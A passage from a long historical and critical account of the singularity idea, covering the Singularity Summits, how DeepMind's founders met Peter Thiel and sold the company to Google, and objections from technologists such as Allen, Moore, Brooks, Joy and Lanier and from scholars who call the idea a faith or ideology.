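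| 2010 | San Francisco | over 600 | Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg (DeepMind), David Hanson (Hanson Robotics) |
| 2011 | New York | – | Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, David Ferrucci (IBM), the investment writer John Mauldin |
| 2012 | San Francisco | about 1,000 | Tallinn, Norvig (Google), Linda Avey (23andMe) |

The 2012 figure comes from the institute's description of its yearly audience in a notice that IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, sent to its staff that December. The institute also called itself a networking centre for scientists, entrepreneurs and investors in the notice.

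The Summit programmes included topics familiar to investors. In 2007, Thiel spoke on financial markets and the Singularity, and Pell spoke on how to fund general AI. The 2008 meeting opened with Bob Pisani, a reporter for the business channel CNBC, questioning Vernor Vinge. In *Singularity Summit 2008*, Modha (2008) called this the highlight of the day. In 2009, Thiel joined a panel on venture capital.

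A weekend ticket to the New York meeting cost $498. If all 800 people had paid full price, ticket sales would have come to about $400,000. Two hedge fund managers told Myers over lunch that they had flown in from London because the Singularity was vital to their work on long-term investments. Brad Templeton's talk on self-driving cars was the crowd's favourite, and an insurance agent asked him what would happen to collision insurance if nobody died in accidents any more.

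Few academic computer scientists shared this interest, according to Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student at Berkeley who did not attend. He told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity. This is only one student's account, and the Summits did draw established researchers, including Norvig, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the neuroscientist Christof Koch. Some of them went there to disagree. In his 2007 talk, Brooks described the Singularity as "a period not an event".

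The speakers' forecasts differed. In 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel told a reporter for The Independent's article *Revenge of the nerds* that he would not be very shocked by a singularity in 2015 or amazed if it took until 2100. He thought Kurzweil played down the uncertainty of creating something far more capable than people. Vassar told the same reporter that either robots would kill you and everyone you loved, or you would live forever.

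The Summit's programme grew to cover much more than AI. The 2010 speakers included a biologist who studied a mouse that regrows tissue and the magician James Randi. At least seven of the 17 sessions listed for 2012 were about other subjects, such as personal genomics, viruses and the history of violence. The Summit and Singularity University also drew some of the same people. Diamandis spoke at the 2008 Summit, and Modha and Mauldin had both attended the school's events before they spoke at the Summit. The two would have seemed similar to a businessman who went to both, although the Summit gave much more time to self-improving AI.

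### How DeepMind's founders reached Thiel

In 2010, Demis Hassabis was a 34-year-old neuroscientist at University College London, a former child chess prodigy and video game designer. He wanted to start a company to build AGI with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, but investors had been disappointed by AI for decades and showed little interest. The closest he had come to a serious backer was David Gammon, an eccentric British financier who saw "a deeply religious aspect to AGI".

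That detail comes from a 2026 history of the company by Sebastian Mallaby, a writer on finance. Ferriss interviewed Mallaby about the book in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*. Mallaby traces the company to a 2009 lecture by Legg, which survives on video. Legg argued that better algorithms, more data and faster computers were leading to an intelligence explosion, with superintelligence arriving in about 2030, and that people might not be able to control it. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, Legg repeated the question with a giggle. Mallaby thinks he laughed because the idea of annihilation is absurd.

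Legg already had ties to the Singularity Institute. He had argued with Yudkowsky about AI safety in the comments on Overcoming Bias in 2008. At the August 2010 Summit, he gave a talk on how to measure intelligence and joined Yudkowsky and Goertzel on a panel. In his own talk, Hassabis proposed combining neuroscience with machine learning as a new approach to AGI.

Hassabis had also come to San Francisco to speak with Thiel for the first time. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) in an interview for *Ego, fear and money*, a history that first appeared in *The New York Times*. They report that Yudkowsky introduced the two men, and that they met at a cocktail party in Thiel's house overlooking the Palace of Fine Arts. This was probably the Summit's opening reception, since The Independent's reporter describes one in an apartment near the Golden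 Gate Bridge that Thiel had lent for the evening.

Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he began with that instead of AI. He told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day, according to Business Insider.

During the Summit, Hassabis told The Independent that he was interested in the singularity but was not a singularitarian. "It's a bit Californian, I think," he said. He expected amazing breakthroughs by 2020 but thought AI was so far from being dangerous that researchers needed to do a lot more work before they could even analyse the dangers.

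This is hard to reconcile with Metz and colleagues' account that the founders believed their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. The three men may have held different views, as Legg was much more worried in 2009 than Hassabis sounded in 2010. *Book review*, on LessWrong, quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", though Mallaby adds that he shared one of its assumptions, that a single elite team had the best chance of building superintelligence safely. By June 2026, Hassabis was willing to use the word, and told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people would look back on this period as "the foothills of the singularity".

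### Who invested, and when

Thiel's venture-capital firm, Founders Fund, was DeepMind's first major investor. Metz and colleagues report that it invested £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million. Mallaby gives a rounder figure of $2 million for half the company. Either sum is about twenty times what Thiel was known to have given the institute by the previous autumn.

The firm also had motives other than superintelligence. Luke Nosek, the partner who argued hardest for the deal, had earlier backed Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX and was looking for another founder like Musk. When Hassabis refused to move to California, the other partners objected to a company in London, and Nosek promised to fly there for board meetings. Thiel told Mallaby that a driven entrepreneur usually has one company inside him, and that for Hassabis it was a company to build AGI. Venture capitalists like such founders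 for their persistence.

Founders Fund was also unusually free to make strange investments. Most firms vote on each investment, and Thiel thought that voting selects companies nobody objects to. In venture capital, almost all the profit comes from a few companies that looked unlikely to succeed at the start, and an investor can lose only the money put in. If nine investments of $2 million fail and a tenth returns $100 million, the investor still gets back five times the total invested. A partner at such a firm could back DeepMind while thinking that AGI would probably not work.

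The partners became less patient as DeepMind asked for more money. In the second and third rounds, they wanted to know what the product would be, which frustrated Hassabis because he thought AGI would transform every product. Nosek kept promising that the firm would lead the next round, but it withdrew from leading series C at the last minute and invested a smaller share. According to the *Book review*, Thiel had given up on investing further by late 2012 because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The two accounts agree that his enthusiasm had faded by then, but they are harder to reconcile on whether his firm invested any more money.

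Tallinn played a smaller part in getting DeepMind started than many people suggest when they name him and Thiel together as the investors behind it. By his own account, he did not take part in series A. His investment fund joined series B and C and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. At the price Google later paid, that stake would have been worth around $6.5 million.

Musk also invested. He met Hassabis at a Founders Fund conference about two years after the first round and showed him round SpaceX. Over lunch there, Musk said he wanted to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk had not thought of this and was speechless, and he soon bought shares to stay close to the technology. Hassabis had won over an investor with an argument about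 superintelligence two years after calling the singularity a bit Californian.

### The sale to Google

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought that was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind as the largest companies began to pay very large sums for researchers. In late 2012, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students auctioned their services. DeepMind dropped out early, and Google won with a bid of $44 million, about twenty times what DeepMind had raised in its first funding round.

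Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind by the end of that year. The founders required that the buyer not use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money but would not accept these conditions. The *Book review* gives a different but compatible reason why the founders turned him down. During a conversation with him, Hassabis decided that Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

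Musk also tried to buy DeepMind and failed. He may have unintentionally helped Google by boasting of his investment to its co-founder Larry Page. Page had also seen DeepMind's software teach itself to play old Atari games. Google bought the company in early 2014 for $650 million.

Google could free Hassabis from raising money, which he disliked, and supply the computing power he wanted. Mallaby estimates that Google spent nearly $10 billion on DeepMind's research over the next ten years, about 15 times the purchase price. The early investors made a large profit but lost any say in what DeepMind did. Musk was unhappy about losing that influence, despite his gains. He attended the new ethics board's first meeting, held at SpaceX in August 2015, and helped found a rival laboratory, OpenAI, a few months later.

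The Singularity Institute played a small part. It gave Legg and Hassabis a place to speak, and Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor they most wanted to meet. It is unclear whether they would have found the money without him.

### The institute sells the Summit

On 6 December 2012, less than two months after the San Francisco meeting, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, along with the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. The institute would take a new name and help to produce some later Summits. Neither side's announcement gave a price.

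The school's chief executive, Rob Nail, wanted to use the conference to gather teaching material and reach more people abroad. He planned to expand it to cover all the school's subjects, including energy, medicine, nanotechnology and entrepreneurship. The conference programme had been broadening for years, so this was a smaller change than it seemed.

Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, said that the meaning of the word "singularity" had broadened since the institute's founding. He also wanted the money for research, and summed up the decision as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The institute told its supporters that it had spent 12 years mainly on building a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes, and that it now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers if it could afford to hire them.

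Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", and the institute could not spend that money on daily operations. It had already tried such a team on a small scale. For a week in November, Yudkowsky and three mathematically trained colleagues, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Barasz, worked on a single problem at the office in Berkeley. They wanted to learn how large the team should be and whether the problem was tractable. They estimated that they had produced enough for one to three papers.

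The institute gave up much of its public role at the same time. The separate Center for Applied Rationality had taken over its rationality training, and Michael Anissimov, who had handled its publicity, left in January 2013. Some supporters welcomed the chance to focus on safety research, according to the *Timeline*. Others worried that the Summit's emphasis on long-term thinking would get lost among the school's other subjects.

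## Objections from inside the technology industry

Many engineers and executives rejected the idea of a singularity, but their reasons conflicted. Paul Allen thought software as intelligent as a person would be too hard to produce by 2045. Bill Joy thought intelligent machines were probably coming and wanted to halt some of the research. Jaron Lanier and Mitch Kapor objected mainly to the belief itself, which both compared to a religion. Progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks on huge amounts of data, has since undermined much of Allen's case. Joy's warning and most of Lanier's complaints still stand.

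Doubters were the majority for most of this period. Markoff (2016) reported in *The New York Times* in April that most AI researchers still dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it was very far off. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* notes that the article came out just before that year's Singularity Summit in New York.

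AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that running today's programs faster will not make them more intelligent. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought each of these was unlikely by 2045.

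They focused mostly on brain science. In a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they write that long periods of laboratory work alternate with unpredictable insights, and that new theories sometimes make scientists reconsider what they thought was settled. They also describe a "complexity brake", in which scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they study a natural system more closely. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their conclusion that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

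They thought copying a brain would not avoid the brake. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. They were no more hopeful about building intelligence from scratch, since AI programs were narrow and brittle and did not seem to be improving exponentially.

Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen did not appear to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. He answered the complexity brake with his argument that the genome is too small to describe a very complicated design. He had made the same argument against Lanier in 2001, adding in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that the genome specifies processes that begin at random and then organise themselves.

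Kurzweil also accused Allen of "scientist's pessimism", the tendency of people struggling with the next step to dismiss forecasts about much later ones. He again cited the human genome project, which had sequenced only 1 per cent of the genome by its halfway point but was on schedule, because seven more doublings would finish the sequencing.

The genome project is a good analogy for understanding the brain only if the task has a fixed size, and Allen and Greaves claimed that it grows. Suppose scientists have to understand the brain one level at a time, and each level takes twice as much work as the last. If the amount of research they can do doubles every two years, they will complete one level every two years. If each level takes three times as much work as the last, they will soon be completing one about every three years. In both cases, exponentially growing research produces only steady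 progress, and the finishing date depends on the number of levels, which nobody knew in 2011. AI Impacts makes a related criticism, that Allen's claims are only qualitative and so cannot show that progress will miss a particular date.

Deep learning has made most of the argument about brain science irrelevant. To train a neural network, engineers choose its general structure and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the results improve. The engineers don't have to know how the finished network works. The transhumanist writer Cannon (2011) had already argued in a reply to Allen, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that people can model systems they do not understand. He was writing about brain scans, but his point applies better to training neural networks.

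By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, although neuroscientists still could not explain how a mathematician's brain solves such problems. Allen and Greaves had underestimated how quickly researchers could make progress from scratch. Kurzweil, too, had expected much more of the software to come from studying the brain. The complexity brake may still apply elsewhere, since researchers struggle to explain how large networks work internally, and each further improvement in AI may take more research than the last. Despite his doubts, Allen, who died in 2018, founded a research institute for AI in 2014.

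### Exponential growth runs out

Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder for whom Moore's law is named, never expected the law to last. At an Intel conference in September 2007, he said that anything physical that grows exponentially comes to an end. According to Fortune (2007), he cited Stephen Hawking's remark that the speed of light and the atomic nature of matter would set the limits. He expected the industry to hit a real limit within 10 to 15 years, though it had surprised him before.

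The size of atoms limits how far chip components can shrink. In 2007, Intel was about to sell chips that it described as 45-nanometre. To double the number of components in the same area every two years, engineers have to halve each component's width every four. At that rate, a 45-nanometre component would be less than 0.2 nanometres wide after 32 years, smaller than a silicon atom.

Growth can also stop because customers don't need more. The roboticist Rodney Brooks used the iPod as an example in his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. A $400 iPod held 10 gigabytes in 2002 and 160 gigabytes in 2007. If capacity had kept doubling every year, it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The largest iPhone that year held 256 gigabytes, because few people needed more room for their music and photographs.

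Kurzweil's answer, that a new kind of hardware takes over from the old one, has proved only partly right. Chip-makers have stayed with silicon but designed chips for neural networks, which AI companies bought in enormous numbers. Computing power for AI has therefore kept growing quickly, even though components shrink more slowly than they used to.

This has postponed Moore's objection without answering it. Large technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. If they doubled that every year for a decade, they would be spending several times world economic output. Growth through higher spending has to slow long before then, though better algorithms or much cheaper chips could replace it. But this limit does not rule out an intelligence explosion, which could begin and end before spending reaches it.

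### What technologists told IEEE Spectrum

The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity in June 2008. Its editors asked ten well-known people for their opinions and commissioned essays from several others. The table covers those ten and two of the essayists, Brooks and Vinge. A dash means the person's published comments give no date.

| Person | Expected a singularity? | When | Reason |
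|---|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge, novelist | Yes | By 2030, barring catastrophe | Computer hardware keeps improving, and several routes lead to superhuman intelligence |
| John Casti, systems researcher | Yes | – | The idea is scientifically and philosophically sound |
| Rodney Brooks, MIT and iRobot | Yes, but gradually | Probably not before 2030 | Machines will improve generation by generation, and AGI still needs breakthroughs |
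| Gordon Bell, Microsoft Research | Broadly | – | He supported the notion but could not see how one exponential would lead to the next |
| Jim Fruchterman, Benetech | Plausible | – | The rate of technological change will shift, though futurists are poor at predicting its effect on society |
| Esther Dyson, investor | Yes, of another kind | – | It will come from biology rather than machines |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Perhaps | Not for a couple of centuries | Life and intelligence are more complex than believers think |
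| Gordon Moore, Intel | Doubtful | Not for a long time | Human development involves hands and bodies as well as intellect |
| Jeff Hawkins, Palm and Numenta | No | Never | Intelligence depends on experience, and growth uses up resources |
| T. J. Rodgers, Cypress Semiconductor | No | – | "If it were there, we would have seen it by now" |
| Steven Pinker, psychologist | No | – | Processing power does not solve every problem |
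| Eric Hahn, investor | Did not say | – | Better health and education for people would achieve more |

The answers can't be counted as votes on a single question, because Dyson and Hawkins were talking about different things. Hawkins expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly, and rejected only the runaway growth that Good had described. The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that the magazine's chart of leading thinkers labelled him a "true believer" who expected a singularity within 30 years, even though it correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance by 2033.

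Some of the reasons were weak. Rodgers compared the singularity to extraterrestrial life, but the fact that something hasn't happened yet is weak evidence about a technology nobody has built. Pinker pointed out that the domed cities and jet packs imagined in his childhood never arrived. That is a good reason not to treat a vivid picture as evidence, but it doesn't address the mechanism proposed for the singularity. Moore admitted that he did not know why he was sceptical. When he died in 2023, Future Timeline (2023) mentioned his scepticism and included a tribute from a member of Reddit's singularity forum, who wrote that Moore's law "practically gave rise to this community".

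Hawkins had the best objection to an intelligence explosion. If intelligence comes mostly from experience and training, a machine cannot become much more intelligent just by redesigning itself, because it still has to learn about the world. Deep learning supports his premise, since networks get nearly all their ability from training. But companies can train a network on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. The need for experience therefore slows machines much less than people, except where machines have to wait for experiments in the physical world.

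AI systems have also begun to help design their successors. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1 per cent. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. The feedback loop Hawkins described now exists. He said that each improvement would never make the next one come faster, and it is not yet known whether he was right.

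Hofstadter has changed his mind about the timing. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that recent AI had made some of his core beliefs collapse and that machines might soon eclipse people. He had always disliked the prospect, and said a world with AI would be "too alien for me", according to Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008). Hawkins still maintained in a March 2021 interview, *We’ll never have true AI without first understanding the brain*, that researchers would need to understand the brain first.

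### Rodney Brooks and the problem of hands

Brooks agreed with Kurzweil that people are machines and that engineers could in principle build others as intelligent. In his 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, he proposed four tests that any AGI would have to pass:

- recognise objects as well as a two-year-old child
- use language as well as a four-year-old
- handle things as deftly as a six-year-old
- understand other people as well as an eight-year-old.

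He thought this might take 10 years or 100. Faster computers had made many problems easier, but he expected to need fundamental breakthroughs as well. He thought a new way of thinking about intelligence might also be needed if some of it turned out not to be computation. Vinge conceded in the same issue that this possibility could be a "showstopper".

Brooks also doubted that AGI would emerge suddenly, though he wondered whether some form of it already existed unnoticed on Google's servers. At the 2007 Singularity Summit, he asked Google's Peter Norvig whether the company had seen any unexpected behaviour in its network, and Norvig said it had not.

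AI systems now easily pass the language test and, on ordinary photographs, the test of recognising objects. They hold conversations that require considerable social understanding, though less than children need on a playground. Handling objects has been the hardest of the four, and Brooks has concentrated on it. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticised companies that train humanlike robots on videos of people doing household tasks. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video captures none of the information they provide. He argued that deep learning succeeded with speech and images because engineers already had good ways to capture sound and pictures, and that they have no comparable way to capture touch.

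This claim is narrower than the one he made in 2008, and more useful because it identifies what is missing. It would be wrong if robots learned dexterity from video or simulation alone. It also has little bearing on an intelligence explosion in software, since an AI can do much of AI research without hands.

Brooks still thinks people expect too much too soon. Since 2018, he has published dated predictions about AI, robots and self-driving cars and graded them every January. His argument that people would stay in control of their machines now looks weaker. He wrote that people would always be a step ahead because they would put the same technology into their own heads and bodies. AI has since improved enormously, while brain implants remain an experimental treatment for a few patients.

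### Bill Joy's alarm

Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, was frightened by Kurzweil's forecast because he believed it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traces his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar after a technology conference in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, then unpublished, and Joy decided that it understated the dangers.

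One passage in Kurzweil's book particularly troubled Joy. According to the passage, people will let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, without deliberately handing over power. Eventually people will depend on them so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Kurzweil reveals only on the next page that he is quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. When Joy raised his worries with Danny Hillis, who had built supercomputers, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

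Joy's main argument was that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could together let a few people cause destruction that had once taken a government. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and closely guarded information, but he thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The machines or microbes they produced could also copy themselves and spread, whereas a bomb goes off only once. A microbe that divided every hour would have more than a billion descendants after 30 hours.

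Joy had helped design three families of microprocessors, which gave him some technical authority on the timing. Until 1999, he had expected Moore's law to run into physical limits around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, which would replace etched transistors with individual molecules, persuaded him that the trend could continue for 30 years. At that rate, computers would be a million times as powerful by 2030, enough for what Kurzweil had in mind.

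Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", giving up research on the most dangerous technologies. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that their development was inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. If Kurzweil was right about inevitability, relinquishment would fail, but the danger would remain. Oversight also has to deal with the small groups that worried Joy, who are the least likely to follow guidelines. The two men's views were closer than this exchange suggests. In October 2005, they co-wrote an article in *The New York Times* condemning the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

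Joy's objection still holds with deep learning, though the details differ. Molecular electronics did not take over, and training the most capable AI requires huge data centres, which few organisations can afford and a government can easily find. But a trained model is a file that anyone can copy, and several companies publish theirs, so the technology can still spread as Joy feared. His argument about dependence requires only machines that often decide better than people do, not self-replication or a singularity. It has become easier to take seriously now that more than a billion people use AI.

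### Jaron Lanier, Mitch Kapor and the belief in AI

Lanier (2000), a pioneer of virtual reality, thought most of his colleagues had accepted a dogma, which he called "cybernetic totalism" in *One Half a Manifesto*. He lists six beliefs that make it up. The first few are philosophical, such as the belief that people are nothing more than patterns of information. The fifth is that Moore's law will make computers better in kind as well as faster. The sixth is that computers will soon become masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020. Lanier called his essay half a manifesto because he still loved working with computers and had left out the positive half.

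Jaron Lanier's technical objection was that somebody has to write the software that starts the process, and people had given "absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software". Real programs break for reasons nobody can fully analyse, and old code makes them hard to improve. Later in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, he says he sees no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". He joked that the likely result was a "Planet of Help Desks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*.

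Deep learning has resolved most of this objection. Nobody programmed the abilities of large language models line by line, and these models now write a great deal of ordinary software. Lanier could fairly reply that the methods behind them were the sort of unforeseen achievement he said was necessary, since faster chips alone would not have been enough.

Lanier's objection about values is harder to settle with evidence. He pointed out that a computer may pass the Turing test because the human judge has become less intelligent. For instance, Americans borrowed money they did not need to raise the credit ratings that simple programs calculated for them. In his view, believing in AI encourages people to put up with bad software and adapt to it. More capable software weakens this complaint because people have less to put up with, but it also gives them more reason to defer to it.

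Lanier asked readers to imagine a "circle of empathy" around the beings whose interests they respect. He left computers outside it and admitted that this choice was a matter of faith. Kurzweil accepted part of the manifesto in *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, agreeing with Lanier that subjective experience is real and important.

Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, told *Fortune* in 2007 that the singularity was "intelligent design for the IQ 140 people" and that a religious impulse drove it. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* likewise connected the idea with an ancient longing to escape death. Kapor also bet Kurzweil $10,000 that no computer would pass for human before 2030, according to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He may have been right about why some people found the forecast attractive, but people can hold a true belief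 for a bad reason, so progress in AI is a better test of the forecast than their motives are.

Lanier has not changed his mind either. In remarks published by Edge, he later developed the religious comparison into an economic argument. Automatic translation depends on human translators, whose texts supply the examples. If people describe the result as the achievement of an AI, he argues, they forget the translators, and the profits go to whoever owns the computers. He compares this to telling labourers that they are building a pyramid for a god when it serves an elite. The argument now applies to far more people, because companies have trained language models on the writing of millions, most of whom they never paid.

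## Scholars who call it a faith, an ideology or hype

Kapor and Lanier dismissed the singularity by comparing it to a religion. Scholars have since used the comparison to explain why the idea spread. Others call it an ideology that justifies the power of technology founders and investors, or hype that raises money and influences governments before anyone can check the forecasts.

These explanations affect how much weight to give the number of believers, though none of them can show that an intelligence explosion won't happen. Agreement among engineers and investors counts for much more if their belief comes from examining the evidence than if it comes from the promise of immortality or a higher share price.

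### Salvation without God

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College in New York, calls the belief "Apocalyptic AI". In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the world, a longing for a new, heavenly one, and the transformation of people into purified bodies that can live there. He finds all three in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

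In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) details the parallels. Moravec and Kurzweil complain that human bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die. They expect evolution, rather than God, to rescue people, who will copy their minds into machines (uploading) and live for ever in virtual worlds. People will also simulate the dead so accurately that they in effect live again, and intelligence will then spread through the universe. Both men present this future as inevitable and close, as the ancient writers presented God's plan. Kurzweil has acknowledged the resemblance and described his work as a "spiritual quest".

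Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that Moravec and Kurzweil predict events in a similar order to one Christian tradition. In that tradition, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys the world and creates a new one. Moravec and Kurzweil expect technology to produce a paradise on earth before machines replace biological life.

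To show that the belief had spread, Geraci notes that Moravec first wrote about uploading in the science-fiction magazine *Analog* in 1978, while by 2009 *Rolling Stone* was profiling Kurzweil and the Tribeca Film Festival had chosen *Transcendent Man* as one of 24 films from more than 2,200 submissions. He also cites the founding of Singularity University, but this is weak evidence for his explanation because the school's students heard far more about startups than about eternal life.

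Geraci uses Japan to argue that religion affects how a society receives robots. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in rocks, trees and manufactured objects. Shinto priests performed rituals when some Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Robots could therefore have a place in religious life without offering anyone an escape from the body. Japan is only one case, though, and its ageing population and its government's promotion of robots could also explain why it welcomed them. Geraci later wrote a book comparing the United States with India. In an extract published by ThePrint, *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, he traces Western apocalyptic thinking from medieval Europe to American fears of the Soviet Union.

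Other scholars have revised Geraci's account. Beth Singler, an anthropologist, argues that anxiety lies behind both the hope and the fear of AI, which may help explain why Kurzweil's optimism and Yudkowsky's pessimism attract some of the same readers. Syed Mustafa Ali objects that Geraci overlooked the history of race and colonialism, an objection Geraci and Robinson call a "powerful remonstrance". Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, applies Geraci's account to a new generation of promoters who say technology will repair the world and free the mind from the body.

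The parallels fit Moravec and Kurzweil much better than they fit Good, whose argument does not involve eternal life, or the later Yudkowsky, who expects machines to kill everyone. A promised date can also come from a growth curve instead of religion. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams took the doubling of coal production as a model for progress in general. In 1909, he predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

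Another reply, from the writer Ozy Brennan in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, is that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. If working together for a better world is enough to make a community a religion, Brennan is "all for religion".

Researchers could test Geraci's explanation with a survey. If it is right, people who grew up with apocalyptic Christianity, or who particularly fear death, should find the idea more convincing than other people with the same technical knowledge. If they do not, religion explains the style of Kurzweil's books better than their success. Geraci instead interviewed AI researchers and enthusiasts of Second Life, an online virtual world, for his 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*. Second Life enthusiasts are likely to be unusually keen on the idea of living in a virtual world.

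Another test is what believers do when a prophecy fails. The 2018 conference behind Geraci and Robinson's symposium met in Bedford, England, in a garden that had belonged to the Panacea Society, a religious group whose members believed it was the original Garden of Eden. The last member died in 2012, after waiting most of her life for Jesus to return. Yudkowsky, by contrast, decided within a few years that his plan for a superintelligence would have been fatal, and reversed it. Religious people change their minds too, but his reversal looks more like a response to an argument than like waiting for a prophecy to come true.

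### An ideology for founders and investors

In 1995, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two media theorists in London, published an essay called "The Californian Ideology". They argued that Silicon Valley had combined the hippies' distrust of authority with a faith in free markets, and had forgotten how much public money went into building computers and the internet. They were writing about the internet boom, but critics of AI have taken up the term. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) associates the term with the view that technological disruption is inevitable and desirable.

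Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, makes a related criticism of the literature on superintelligence. Most authors treat giving a machine the goals its programmers intend as a technical problem and don't question the economy in which companies will use the machine. Kurzweil, for instance, wrote that an open free-market system gives the best chance of AI that serves human interests.

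Pueyo's thought experiment assumes that engineers have solved the technical problem and that superintelligent systems help to run companies in a lightly regulated market. He works from an accounting identity:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to investors − depreciation − taxes

Companies that keep more of their earnings can expand faster, so over time they displace the others. Suppose two companies each produce $100 million a year and spend $80 million on wages, depreciation and taxes. One pays its investors $10 million and keeps $10 million for growth. The other has no outside owners to pay, so it keeps all $20 million. Pueyo concludes that competition would push payments to investors towards zero, along with wages, and that the rich have little reason to expect to be spared. If he is right, investors benefit from the ideology only until its forecast comes true.

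The best-known version of the ideological explanation comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres. In a 2024 paper, they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, the Extropians' philosophy
- singularitarianism, the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon
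- cosmism, which looks forward to settling space and creating new kinds of mind
- rationalism, meaning the ideas of the rationalist community
- effective altruism, which uses evidence and reasoning to try to do as much good as possible
- longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures, used investigative reporting to trace money between organisations, and consulted histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They conclude that the seven movements have common roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a eugenicist. Gebru and Torres also find that the movements share members, expect either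 paradise or doom, and place great weight on IQ.

Gebru and Torres list Thiel, Tallinn, Musk and the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman among the wealthy people who hold such views or share the vision of the future behind them. They estimate that the billionaires and former billionaires on the list have put tens of billions of dollars into the movements, and argue that this money motivated much of the work on AGI. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, adds that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while their makers use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

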